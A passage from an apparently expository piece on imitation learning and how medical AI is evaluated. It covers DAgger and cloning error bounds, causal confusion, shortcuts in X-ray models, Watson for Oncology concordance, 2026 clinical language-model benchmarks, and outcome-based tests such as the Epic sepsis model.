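4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat from the second step.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. Ordinary behaviour cloning did not improve as the human expert drove more laps, because the laps were all very similar and contained few examples of recovery. With DAgger, which added about a lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its data did not show how to get away from one.

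DAgger's extra loss is guaranteed to be at most roughly uεH, where ε is the error rate in the situations the policy reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately. On a wide, empty road a good driver can quickly undo a small steering error, so u is small. If u is 1, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. On a cliff road, where one error may be fatal, u can be as large as H, which brings the bound back to 10. DAgger therefore helps most where mistakes are recoverable. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case even a learner that can ask the expert what to do cannot avoid the quadratic growth, because it has no information about situations it never reached during training.

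The labels are also hard to collect, because the expert has to make rapid steering corrections that have no effect on the car. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) consider this impractical in many settings. They analysed a case where the expert's recordings are varied enough that the policy reaches any situation at most C times as often as the expert did. The extra loss from ordinary cloning is then at most CuεH, which grows in proportion to H instead of its square. With C at 10 and u at 1, the bound in the example is 1. The shifted camera images in NVIDIA's training data similarly added variety.

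### Training on whole journeys

Part of the quadratic growth comes from how developers train the policy, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Ross and Bagnell counted mismatches one step at a time, whereas Foster and colleagues analysed the logarithmic loss, which many developers already use. The policy gives each possible action a probability, and the loss at each step is log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the action the expert took. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Minimising the sum of these losses over a journey maximises the probability that the policy would choose every one of the expert's actions.

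This matters because the extra loss is at most R times the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere on the journey, where R is the most that a whole journey can cost. That chance is the same whether the expert or the policy is driving, because both pass through the same situations until they first disagree. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to estimate it. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

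extra loss ≤ 8R · log(2N/δ) / n

where N is the number of candidate policies and n the number of recorded journeys. With a million candidates, 95% confidence and 14,000 journeys, the extra loss is at most about 1% of R, whether a journey has 100 steps or 10,000. If the only loss is a crash that ends the journey, R is 1 at any length, and the bound does not grow with H at all. If every step can cost up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows linearly.

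The two results are compatible because one starts from the error rate per step and the other from the chance of any mistake on the whole journey. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, the chance that a 100-step journey contains a mistake can be as high as 0.1. The maximum loss is 100, so the expected loss is at most 100 × 0.1 = 10. If training brings the chance of any mistake on the whole journey down to 0.001, the bound falls to 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

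Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to copy other networks. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not noticeably increase the loss. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, longer strings increased the loss because they required a more complex expert network.

The guarantee depends on two conditions that human driving may not meet. The first is that some candidate policy reproduces the expert exactly. If none does, a factor of H can return. The second is that the expert acts consistently, unlike drivers who pass the same obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. When the expert's choices are partly random and every step counts towards the loss, the number of journeys needed can grow as H², and questioning the expert during training does not prevent this in general.

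### When the action is a number

Counting mismatches works for discrete choices, such as a chess move or whether to brake. But a policy will almost never match an expert's steering angle exactly, so its error rate is about 1 and the bounds above guarantee nothing. Developers instead measure the distance between the policy's angle and the expert's, but a policy with small errors can still drift away from the situations the expert encountered. If each deviation grows by 10% per step, a deviation of one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

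Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such exponential growth can occur even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner has too little data to tell which system it is in. Each expert's corrections keep its own system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but a poor imitation of either expert. A learner that imitates well on the recorded data therefore risks destabilising the system it is in.

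The result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a smooth policy with one fixed action for each situation. A network that outputs a single steering command nearly fits this description. If the system can be unstable, no method that uses only the expert's recordings can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case. In a simulation of a stable system built to be difficult, the cloned policy eventually did worse than both random commands and no commands at all. These are worst cases, and the proof does not show that a car on an ordinary road is one of them.

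Simchowitz and colleagues also found that ordinary cloning works when the expert's recordings are spread out enough around the usual path. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed two common practices that avoid the exponential growth without repeatedly questioning the expert.

In action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before it uses a new observation. This works if the system is stable without any control, because deviations then have time to fade before the policy reacts to them. But a car that commits to half a second of steering cannot respond to a pedestrian who steps out during that time.

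The other practice is to add small random disturbances to the expert's commands during demonstrations, so that the recordings include slight departures from the usual path and the expert's corrections. This can work even when the system is unstable on its own, provided the expert can steady it. On a simulated running robot, it did about as well as methods that repeatedly ask the expert what to do. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger, one of those methods, sometimes did worse than adding disturbances, partly because its poor early policies collected unhelpful data.

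### Shortcuts and causal confusion

A model can also have a low error rate because it relies on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to what the label stands for.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. Their network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC is the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with a fracture above a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5. Networks could also identify the scanner model from the image, with an AUC of 1.00, and the scanner was one of many features of the patient's care associated with fractures. A scanner can predict fractures if, for example, staff use it mostly for emergencies.

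To find out what the fracture network relied on, the researchers chose test images so that patients with and without fractures were alike in age, sex, symptoms, scanner and other details of their care. The AUC fell to 0.52, no better than guessing. Balancing only the patients' characteristics had lowered it to 0.67, so information about both the patients and their care had contributed. Another team's model kept an AUC of 0.99 in a similar test, although the researchers had fewer variables to balance. Shortcuts are therefore avoidable, but an ordinary test on images from the same hospital cannot detect them, because they work there too.

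The shortcut can disappear at another hospital. To test this, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from two hospitals, chosen so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one as at the other. This network did better on new X-rays from those two hospitals than a network trained with equal rates, but no better on X-rays from a third.

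In driving, a policy's own actions can break a pattern it learned from the expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network trained on images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driving very well, but the light is an effect of braking, so on the road it stays off until something else applies the brake. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to use the pedestrian ahead instead, and it drives better despite having less information. De Haan and colleagues call the first network's error causal misidentification, and other researchers call it causal confusion.

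Measuring agreement with the expert can miss this error. Suppose a driver brakes during one continuous stretch of a 1,000-step drive. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only twice, when the braking starts and when it ends, so it agrees with the driver 99.8% of the time. But when the policy drives by itself, it repeats its own previous action, so if it starts without braking, it will never brake.

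De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The network that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than the one that did not. But when it drove, it covered about half as much distance as the other network and needed more than twice as many interventions.

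Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. Spencer and colleagues argue that causal confusion does not explain them when the model can observe everything relevant. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a model flexible enough to reproduce the expert, cloning would learn from the rare moments when the driver starts to brake and the light is still off. They attribute the failures to too little data or too limited a model, combined with a policy whose mistakes affect its later inputs. They agree with de Haan and colleagues that the problem is different when a cause is hidden. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives the example of a hazard that makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. If the model cannot observe the hazard, more recordings of the same kind will not teach it when to brake.

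The problem persists in current robotics, and Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They trained a small network to correct a large robot model's actions, using data from a human operator who takes over when the robot goes wrong. If the small network receives the large model's proposed action as an input, it can cancel that action and is then left to learn the whole task from a handful of examples. Removing the input, much like covering the dashboard, avoided this. Success at plugging a connector into a socket rose from 10% to 53.3% after two hours of human data.

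### Conditions for generalisation

Together, these results give four conditions under which a policy that matches an expert's recorded actions should also perform nearly as well as the expert when it is used.

- The model has the information the expert acts on. Otherwise it may learn to follow the brake light because it cannot observe the hazard. The emergency doctors in Alur and colleagues' study likewise used facts about bleeding patients that were missing from the standard score.
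- The training data cover the cases the model will meet. Spencer and colleagues' bound gets worse as the policy visits situations that were rarer in the expert's recordings. The data also need cases in which a shortcut and the right answer disagree, such as fractures and healthy hips photographed on the same scanner.
- The expert's standard is stable. Foster and colleagues' strongest guarantee holds for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and an inconsistent expert can require far more data. A standard that changes over time is a further problem, because all the bounds measure error against the expert who made the recordings. After a guideline changes, a model may still agree perfectly with the old one.
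- The model's actions do not carry it outside the data. A model that reads separate scans meets this condition automatically. A driving model does not, and Ross and Bagnell's bound shows how much a small error rate can then cost. Expert labels for the model's own mistakes, or disturbances added during the demonstrations, can extend the data to the places where its errors lead.

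## Medical models compared with clinicians' own answers

Researchers often test a medical model on past cases by counting how often its answers match those of clinicians. The score depends on which clinicians answered and how the researchers combined their answers.

### Retinal photographs

Gulshan and colleagues counted a test image as needing referral if at least half of the ophthalmologists who graded it said so. For this grading, the researchers chose the ophthalmologists who had been most consistent when they saw the same photograph twice. These doctors repeated their own referral decision about 96% of the time. They had also helped to label the training images, so the network may have learned some of the grading habits of the doctors whose decisions it was later tested against. The researchers called for a further test against experts who had played no part in the network's development.

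Majority voting also fails when most of the graders miss the same thing. Krause and colleagues compared the consensus their three retina specialists reached by discussion with a majority vote of three other ophthalmologists and found 193 differences. Missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) caused 36%, and marks on the image, such as those left by dust on the lens, caused another 20%. The specialists also had to clarify the boundaries between grades, because the standard definitions left some cases ambiguous. Their consensus corrected oversights, but it also includes some conventions that only these three doctors had agreed on.

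Agreeing grades through discussion takes too long for a large training set, so the team did this for only 3,737 images, which it used to help choose settings such as image resolution. It trained the network on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades. The reference standard affected which settings looked worthwhile. Higher resolution improved the network's detection of mild disease by only about 1% when the team scored it against a majority vote, but raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the team scored it against the consensus. A microaneurysm may fill no more than one pixel of a low-resolution image, and under a majority vote, detecting it doesn't improve the network's score if most of the graders overlooked it.

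The finished network agreed with the consensus about as well as individual doctors did. It scored 0.84 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the ophthalmologists and 0.82 to 0.91 for the retina specialists, though the specialists' own first grades had contributed to the consensus. The team had set the network to avoid missing disease, so when it was wrong by two grades or more, it overstated the disease 53 times and understated it 3 times. The ophthalmologists' majority vote overstated it 14 times and understated it 22 times. Kappa penalises overstatement and understatement equally, although a needless appointment usually does a patient less harm than untreated disease.

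### Watson for Oncology

A retinal grade describes something visible in a photograph, but the choice of a cancer treatment also depends on which drugs are sold in the country, what patients can afford and what local doctors are used to. These local differences were a problem for IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments and went on sale in 2015.

A couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, decided what IBM's Watson should recommend for cancer patients with particular characteristics, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT. Watson showed recommended treatments in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. It also searched the medical literature for supporting studies, but those studies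 did not determine the recommendation.

STAT's reporters watched three of the hospital's oncologists train the program on bladder cancer. The doctors had to choose a treatment for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said removing the bladder seldom cures such patients, and the radiation oncologist pointed out that not every decision had a randomised trial to support it, but they still had to assign the colours. Later sessions used the hospital's real cases, but the program still learned from its doctors' treatment preferences rather than from patients' survival. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended this as "a very unapologetic bias" based on vast experience.

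According to internal documents described in STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), Watson's bad advice was largely due to its training, which used a small number of invented patients and the views of a few specialists for each cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the bad recommendations came from system testing and that no actual patient had received them (Advisory Board, 2018). The hospital also said it had originally trained the program on real patients, before IBM switched to invented ones. IBM called the report "not an accurate or timely representation" (Fortune, 2018).

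Hospitals elsewhere judged Watson mainly by concordance, or how often its acceptable options included the treatment local doctors chose. The local choice usually came from a tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss each patient. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects the following rates. The Thai figures come from past cases in a study of 590 patients.

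| Country | Breast | Lung | Colon | Rectal | Stomach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96% | 81% | 93% | – |
| Thailand | 70% | 93% | 90% | 94% | 82% |
| China | 79% | 97% | – | – | – |

Watson's treatment recommendations agreed with clinicians' decisions for 91% of 250 patients with colon or rectal cancer at a hospital in Shanghai, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*. Oncologists at one hospital in Denmark agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases and dropped the project.

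Part of the variation comes from how agreement is defined. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea. The table shows how much the agreement rate rises for the same patients when Watson's orange options count as well as the green ones.

| Cancer | Patients | Green only | Green or orange |
|---|---|---|---|
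| Breast | 890 | 61% | 89% |
| Rectal | 148 | 82% | 90% |
| Lung | 374 | 36% | 80% |
| Stomach | 107 | 30% | 58% |

Studies also differed in how they handled patients for whom Watson had no advice. One Chinese study of lung cancer excluded 33 of its 182 patients for this reason before calculating its rate.

Most of the remaining variation reflects differences in medical practice and in what patients and insurers pay for. Chinese and American doctors treat stomach cancer differently but colon cancer similarly, which fits the lower concordance for stomach cancer. Concordance in the Chinese lung cancer study was 65.8%, but by the study's calculation it would have reached 93.2% if Watson had offered two treatments used locally. Some Chinese patients could not afford trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug that Watson recommended. In South Korea, Watson and the tumour board both recommended regorafenib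 for some patients with advanced rectal cancer, but national insurance did not cover it and some of these patients received an older drug. The Danish doctors thought that Watson gave too much weight to American studies.

A model trained on a local board's decisions can avoid many of these differences. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists a model that predicted which breast cancer patients a board would recommend for chemotherapy. In one version of the test, the model identified 93% of the patients the board chose and 89% of those the board did not. The guidelines of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) matched the board on 97% of the first group but only 12% of the second. The model predicted the board's decisions much better overall, but this does not show that the board's patients fared better than they would have under the guidelines.

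Many of Watson's disagreements with local doctors were not medical errors, but some were serious. One Chinese patient had both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended standard chemotherapy and radiotherapy, which could have spread the tuberculosis and quickly killed the patient, so the doctors treated the tuberculosis first. A concordance rate counts this case the same as a disagreement over the price of a drug.

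High concordance could be equally hard to interpret. At a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Their agreement reflected reliance on the program, so it was not evidence that the advice was good. Watson may have helped patients whom generalists would otherwise have treated unaided, but IBM had not completed any study of its effect on patients when STAT investigated. In seven of the nine studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, the researchers either did not blind the participants or did not explain their blinding method. Watson's advice may therefore have influenced some of the boards it was compared with.

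The doctors' own standard also changed. Treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer were revised within a week of a conference presentation, and Watson's lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that keeping the system up to date had been a struggle.

### Language models in 2026

Language models learn from far more than one hospital's preferences, but researchers still need to check the models' answers with clinicians or against documents that clinicians wrote.

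*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,536 items. Physicians broke each expected answer into separate criteria, such as calculating an index correctly or recommending a particular follow-up test, and linked every medical claim to a passage in a guideline or similar source. Every model correctly answered at least 311 of the 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines. But when the models received a real laboratory report and had to recognise the clinical problem themselves, they scored only 18% to 45% of the available points. Part of that shortfall arose because some criteria required the model to name its source, often a Chinese guideline, although the prompt did not ask for one.

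An automated grader decided whether each answer met the criteria. To check it, three physicians each independently made the 1,296 judgements that the grader made about one model's answers. The grader's kappa with the majority of the three was 0.861. The researchers also compared each physician with a reference made from the other two, using a fourth physician to settle disagreements between those two. The average kappa was 0.810. Both references are in effect majorities of three people, but not the same three, so the two kappas are only roughly comparable.

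The figures also measure only skill at marking answers. No physicians took the benchmark themselves, so it cannot show whether the ten models answered better or worse than doctors would. The physicians who marked the answers agreed least about whether a model had applied evidence correctly to the patient. On those criteria their kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, and the grader's was 0.697. Zhao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ambiguity in the judgements and warn against reading the grader's higher figure as an advantage.

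*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care. None of the models was correct on 845 of them (42.1%). The correct answers came from NCCN guidelines for 1,586 decisions and from published case reports of colorectal cancer for the other 419, rather than from a panel's vote. In the case reports, the treatment that doctors had given counted as correct.

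| What the model had to do | Items | No model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Send the patient to another section of the same guideline | 136 | 77% |
| Name the treatment given in a case report | 419 | 66% |
| Choose the right guideline pathway | 110 | 65% |
| Ask for missing information | 348 | 47% |
| Ask for evidence to decide between pathways | 69 | 35% |
| Choose between permitted treatments | 920 | 22% |
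| All items, including three of another type | 2,005 | 42% |

The 42% figure covers only items that all nine models got wrong, so it is lower than any single model's failure rate. The best single model solved 34% of the items. At least one model solved 58%, but a doctor could reach that figure only by knowing which model to believe on each item. The result describes models released between June 2025 and April 2026.

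The case reports raise the share of items that no model solved, for a reason that has little to do with medical knowledge. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, and a model failed a case-report item if it did not reproduce what one doctor had done, even if its own suggestion was reasonable. On the guideline items alone, that share was 35.7%.

The marking was also strict. A program compared the models' wording with the official answer, and on 57% of the unsolved items it rated all nine answers as partly correct. Two oncologists agreed with 93% of the verdicts they checked, and disagreed with the rest over whether an answer was partly or fully correct. Two other oncologists reviewed the official answers to 80 unsolved items, and both rejected only two of them. This is good evidence that most of the guideline answers were sound, but the sample included only three case reports, too few to tell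 us much about them.

For safety, the type of error matters more than the total number of errors. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview committed to an action too early on about 21% of the guideline items, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. GPT-5.5's overall score was still statistically indistinguishable from those of four more cautious models.

Even when a study includes a score for clinicians, the comparison may be uneven. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its diagnostic system was 90.4% accurate on 80 patients with acute abdominal illness, against 88.8% for clinicians, a difference of about one patient. The clinicians' figure came from an earlier study in which they received all the test results at once, whereas the system had to decide which tests to request.

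Some clinical questions have no agreed answer. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Eight physicians rated whether each option promoted, violated or did not affect four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and justice. On average, two physicians gave the same rating 59% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a value, while 17% were about whether it promoted or violated that value.

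That 59% concerns the ratings of values. A separate panel of 25 physicians chose between the treatment options, and their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.244. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option won more than 70% of the votes. The language models were far more consistent. The researchers asked each of twelve models about each dilemma ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in about four-fifths of the dilemmas. The models were no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided the physicians. If many hospitals used the same model, its way of weighing these values could replace the range of views that patients now meet among doctors.

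### Why a model can outscore the physicians

A model can agree with a panel more often than the average physician does without knowing any more medicine. Suppose that physicians answer a set of yes-or-no questions and that each question has a usual answer, which every physician gives 90% of the time. The other 10% are independent slips. The majority of three physicians then gives the usual answer with probability

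0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

A model that always gives the usual answer agrees with this majority 97.2% of the time. A fourth physician, who has the same knowledge but slips in 10% of cases, agrees with it 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 87.8% of the time. The model scores nearly ten points higher only because it makes no slips.

Suppose the usual answer is medically wrong on a fifth of the questions. This does not affect the model's or the physician's score, but it lowers the score of a model that is always right.

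| Reference standard | Model that gives the usual answer | Another physician | Model that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 90.0% | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 87.8% | 78.3% |
| Majority of five | 99.1% | 89.3% | 79.5% |

The first column of percentages shows the highest score any model can get in this example, however good it is, because no model can predict the panel's slips. A larger panel raises this ceiling by cancelling out more of the slips, but it barely raises the score of the model that is always right, which can never exceed 80%. The ceiling is much lower where physicians are truly divided. If they split 55 to 45 on a dilemma, no fixed answer can match a randomly chosen physician more than 55% of the time.

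Gulshan and colleagues observed this ceiling in practice. They tested the same trained network while changing only the number of grades per image in the test data. With one grade per image instead of an average of 4.5, the network's measured specificity (the share of healthy images it leaves unflagged) fell by 36% at a setting that caught 97% of the disease. Using more grades per image in the training data made no such difference, probably because training on many images already averages out individual grading errors.

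The same effect could explain why the automated grader in the study by Zhao and colleagues scored above the average physician, although their data cannot confirm it. The grader might also have applied some criteria more accurately than the physicians did. To find out, someone would have to examine the cases where the grader disagreed with the majority and establish the correct answer by other means.

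### When to trust the comparison

The best argument for testing a model against clinicians' answers is that researchers can do it before any patient depends on the model. They don't have to wait years for outcomes, and they can include decisions whose results nobody will ever observe. The Danish hospital learned from such a comparison that Watson did not suit its doctors. Researchers can also improve the reference standard, as Krause and colleagues did through discussion, and clinicians can use the remaining disagreements to find cases worth examining, like that of the patient with tuberculosis. The argument is strongest for tasks such as retinal grading, where trained people can see most of what matters and resolve many of their differences by discussing them.

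A good test score is evidence of performance only on the kinds of cases in the test. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, classified 18,707 questions from six public benchmarks of health advice for consumers. Only 5.5% of the questions were about managing a chronic disease, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Fewer than 1% of the questions involved self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Developers can fix such gaps by adding more of these cases.

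The main weakness of scoring a model against a panel of clinicians is that the score counts the model as wrong when it correctly disagrees with the panel and as right when it repeats the panel's mistakes. Adding more cases of the same kind will not fix this. To fix it, researchers need data on patient outcomes, which critics say such benchmarks ignore. For example, a biopsy can show that a model was right to flag a scan that every radiologist on the panel had judged normal.

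## Medical models tested against patient outcomes and in new hospitals

Researchers can avoid a panel's mistakes by scoring a model against something the panel did not decide, such as how much pain a patient reports or whether an operation helped. In the simplest design, they keep the same images and change only the label.

### Knee X-rays and reported pain

Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis, the wearing down of the joint, from X-rays. Black patients report more pain on average than other patients whose knees have the same grade, and so do patients with lower incomes or less education. Some people suspect that causes outside the knee, such as stress, explain the difference. Stanford HAI's *Better Measuring Stick* describes another possibility, that the standard grade doesn't measure some of the damage that causes pain.

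Pierson and colleagues tested that possibility in 2021 by training a neural network to predict each patient's answers to a pain questionnaire from the X-ray. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the study as a rare case of researchers building an algorithm to remedy a health disparity. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the team trained the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295. The network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for, so its training still relied partly on expert labels.

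The researchers then measured how much the racial gap in pain shrank when they adjusted for severity. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades removed 9% of the gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), and adjusting for the network's scores removed 43%.

The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grades left out. Training a network on the grades would not have rewarded it for finding that information, even with a larger panel of radiologists using the same scale. When the researchers removed Black, lower-income or less educated patients from the training data and kept the number of patients the same, the network predicted pain less well and explained less of the gaps.

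The remaining 57% of the racial gap may come from factors outside the knee, damage that X-rays cannot show, or errors in the network's scores. Doctors use severity when they decide whom to offer a knee replacement, so the new score could change who gets one. But the researchers did not treat anyone according to the score, so we don't know whether those patients would do better.

### Heart attacks in patients whom doctors never tested

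In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) asks of any medical AI, "which variable is it predicting?" For knees, the researchers could switch to a better variable, patients' pain, because every participant reported it regardless of how the radiologist read the X-ray. This is harder in emergency departments, because when a doctor decides not to test a patient for a heart attack, there is no test result for that patient.

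Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital. Doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery after 3% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery. The researchers counted a test as positive if either treatment followed, and trained a model to predict positive tests from 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived. The model's target therefore still depends partly on a cardiologist's decision to treat.

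The model separated useful tests from wasteful ones among tested patients whose data was not used in training. In the lowest tenth of predicted risk, 1% of tests were followed by treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. The average test cost $89,714 per year of life saved, which looks acceptable by usual standards, but the researchers estimated that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

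The model also gave high risks to many patients whom doctors had not tested. If its predictions were right, doctors had missed 2,738 positives among the high-risk untested patients, although the same data contained only 266 actual positives. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. Doctors had information that the model lacked, including electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all of the highest-risk untested patients. Using the model's original predictions in place of the missing test results would therefore have counted many sound decisions as errors.

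The researchers instead looked for signs of missed heart attacks in three steps:

1. They counted deaths, confirmed heart damage and dangerous heart rhythms in the 30 days after the visit. Doctors' usual decision rules call for considering a test when this risk reaches 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all eligible untested patients, but 8.3% among the 0.9% of them with the highest predicted risk.
2. They checked whether doctors had noticed the danger but thought the patient too frail for treatment. Doctors give an ECG to almost anyone they suspect of heart trouble, so the researchers looked at high-risk patients who had not had one. Their rate was still 4.3%.
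3. They used the fact that some shifts test more than others and that patients do not choose their shift. Patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better on average, but high-risk patients did. The researchers estimated that moving the riskiest fifth of patients to the shifts that test most would cut deaths within a year by 2.5 percentage points, from a base rate of 7.7%.

The shift comparison is the best evidence of the three that testing itself would have helped, because it comes closest to a random experiment. But it covers only patients whose chance of being tested depends on the shift, not those who would go untested on any shift. The researchers repeated the first part of the analysis on 4.4 million visits by patients with Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, and again found both too much testing and too little. Those records had no ECGs or shift times,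 so they could not repeat the second and third steps.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found that the linear model that best predicted whom doctors tested used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test's result used 224. Doctors gave too much weight to some obvious signs. For example, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk. Goldberg's models beat the psychologists by removing inconsistency, but doctors make these errors consistently, so a model trained on their decisions would repeat them.

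### Models that learn the doctor's suspicion

A model can be trained to predict the right outcome and still learn mostly from doctors. The best-documented example is a model that predicts sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes.

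Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis scores on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The scores had an AUC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Epic's own studies at three sites had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

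Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, a definition that one of the researchers called imprecise in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it reduces false alarms. A higher threshold does reduce false alarms, but it also misses more cases, and it cannot raise the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

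A second Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), examined when the model made its correct predictions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, using three different cut-off times. A stay counted as flagged if any score before the cut-off reached the hospital's alert threshold of 6.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
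|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model's alerts were right about 5% of the time. About 5% of all the patients developed sepsis, so picking patients at random would have worked as well.

Kamran and colleagues attribute the pattern to the orders that doctors enter in the record. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a test for lactate (which rises in severe illness), fluids or antibiotics. Once the order is in the record, the model, which uses antibiotics as one of its inputs, can give a higher score before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. In an ordinary evaluation of the model, the higher score counts as an early warning because it came before the criteria were met, although the doctor had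 already acted. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, saying that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

The researchers credit Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues with proposing this type of evaluation, which tests whether a model adds to clinicians' knowledge or only reflects what they already suspect. One way to find out is to repeat the test with different kinds of order. When Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before a blood culture, which doctors often order when they strongly suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. When they counted only those made before an order for fluids, it fell to 0.61.

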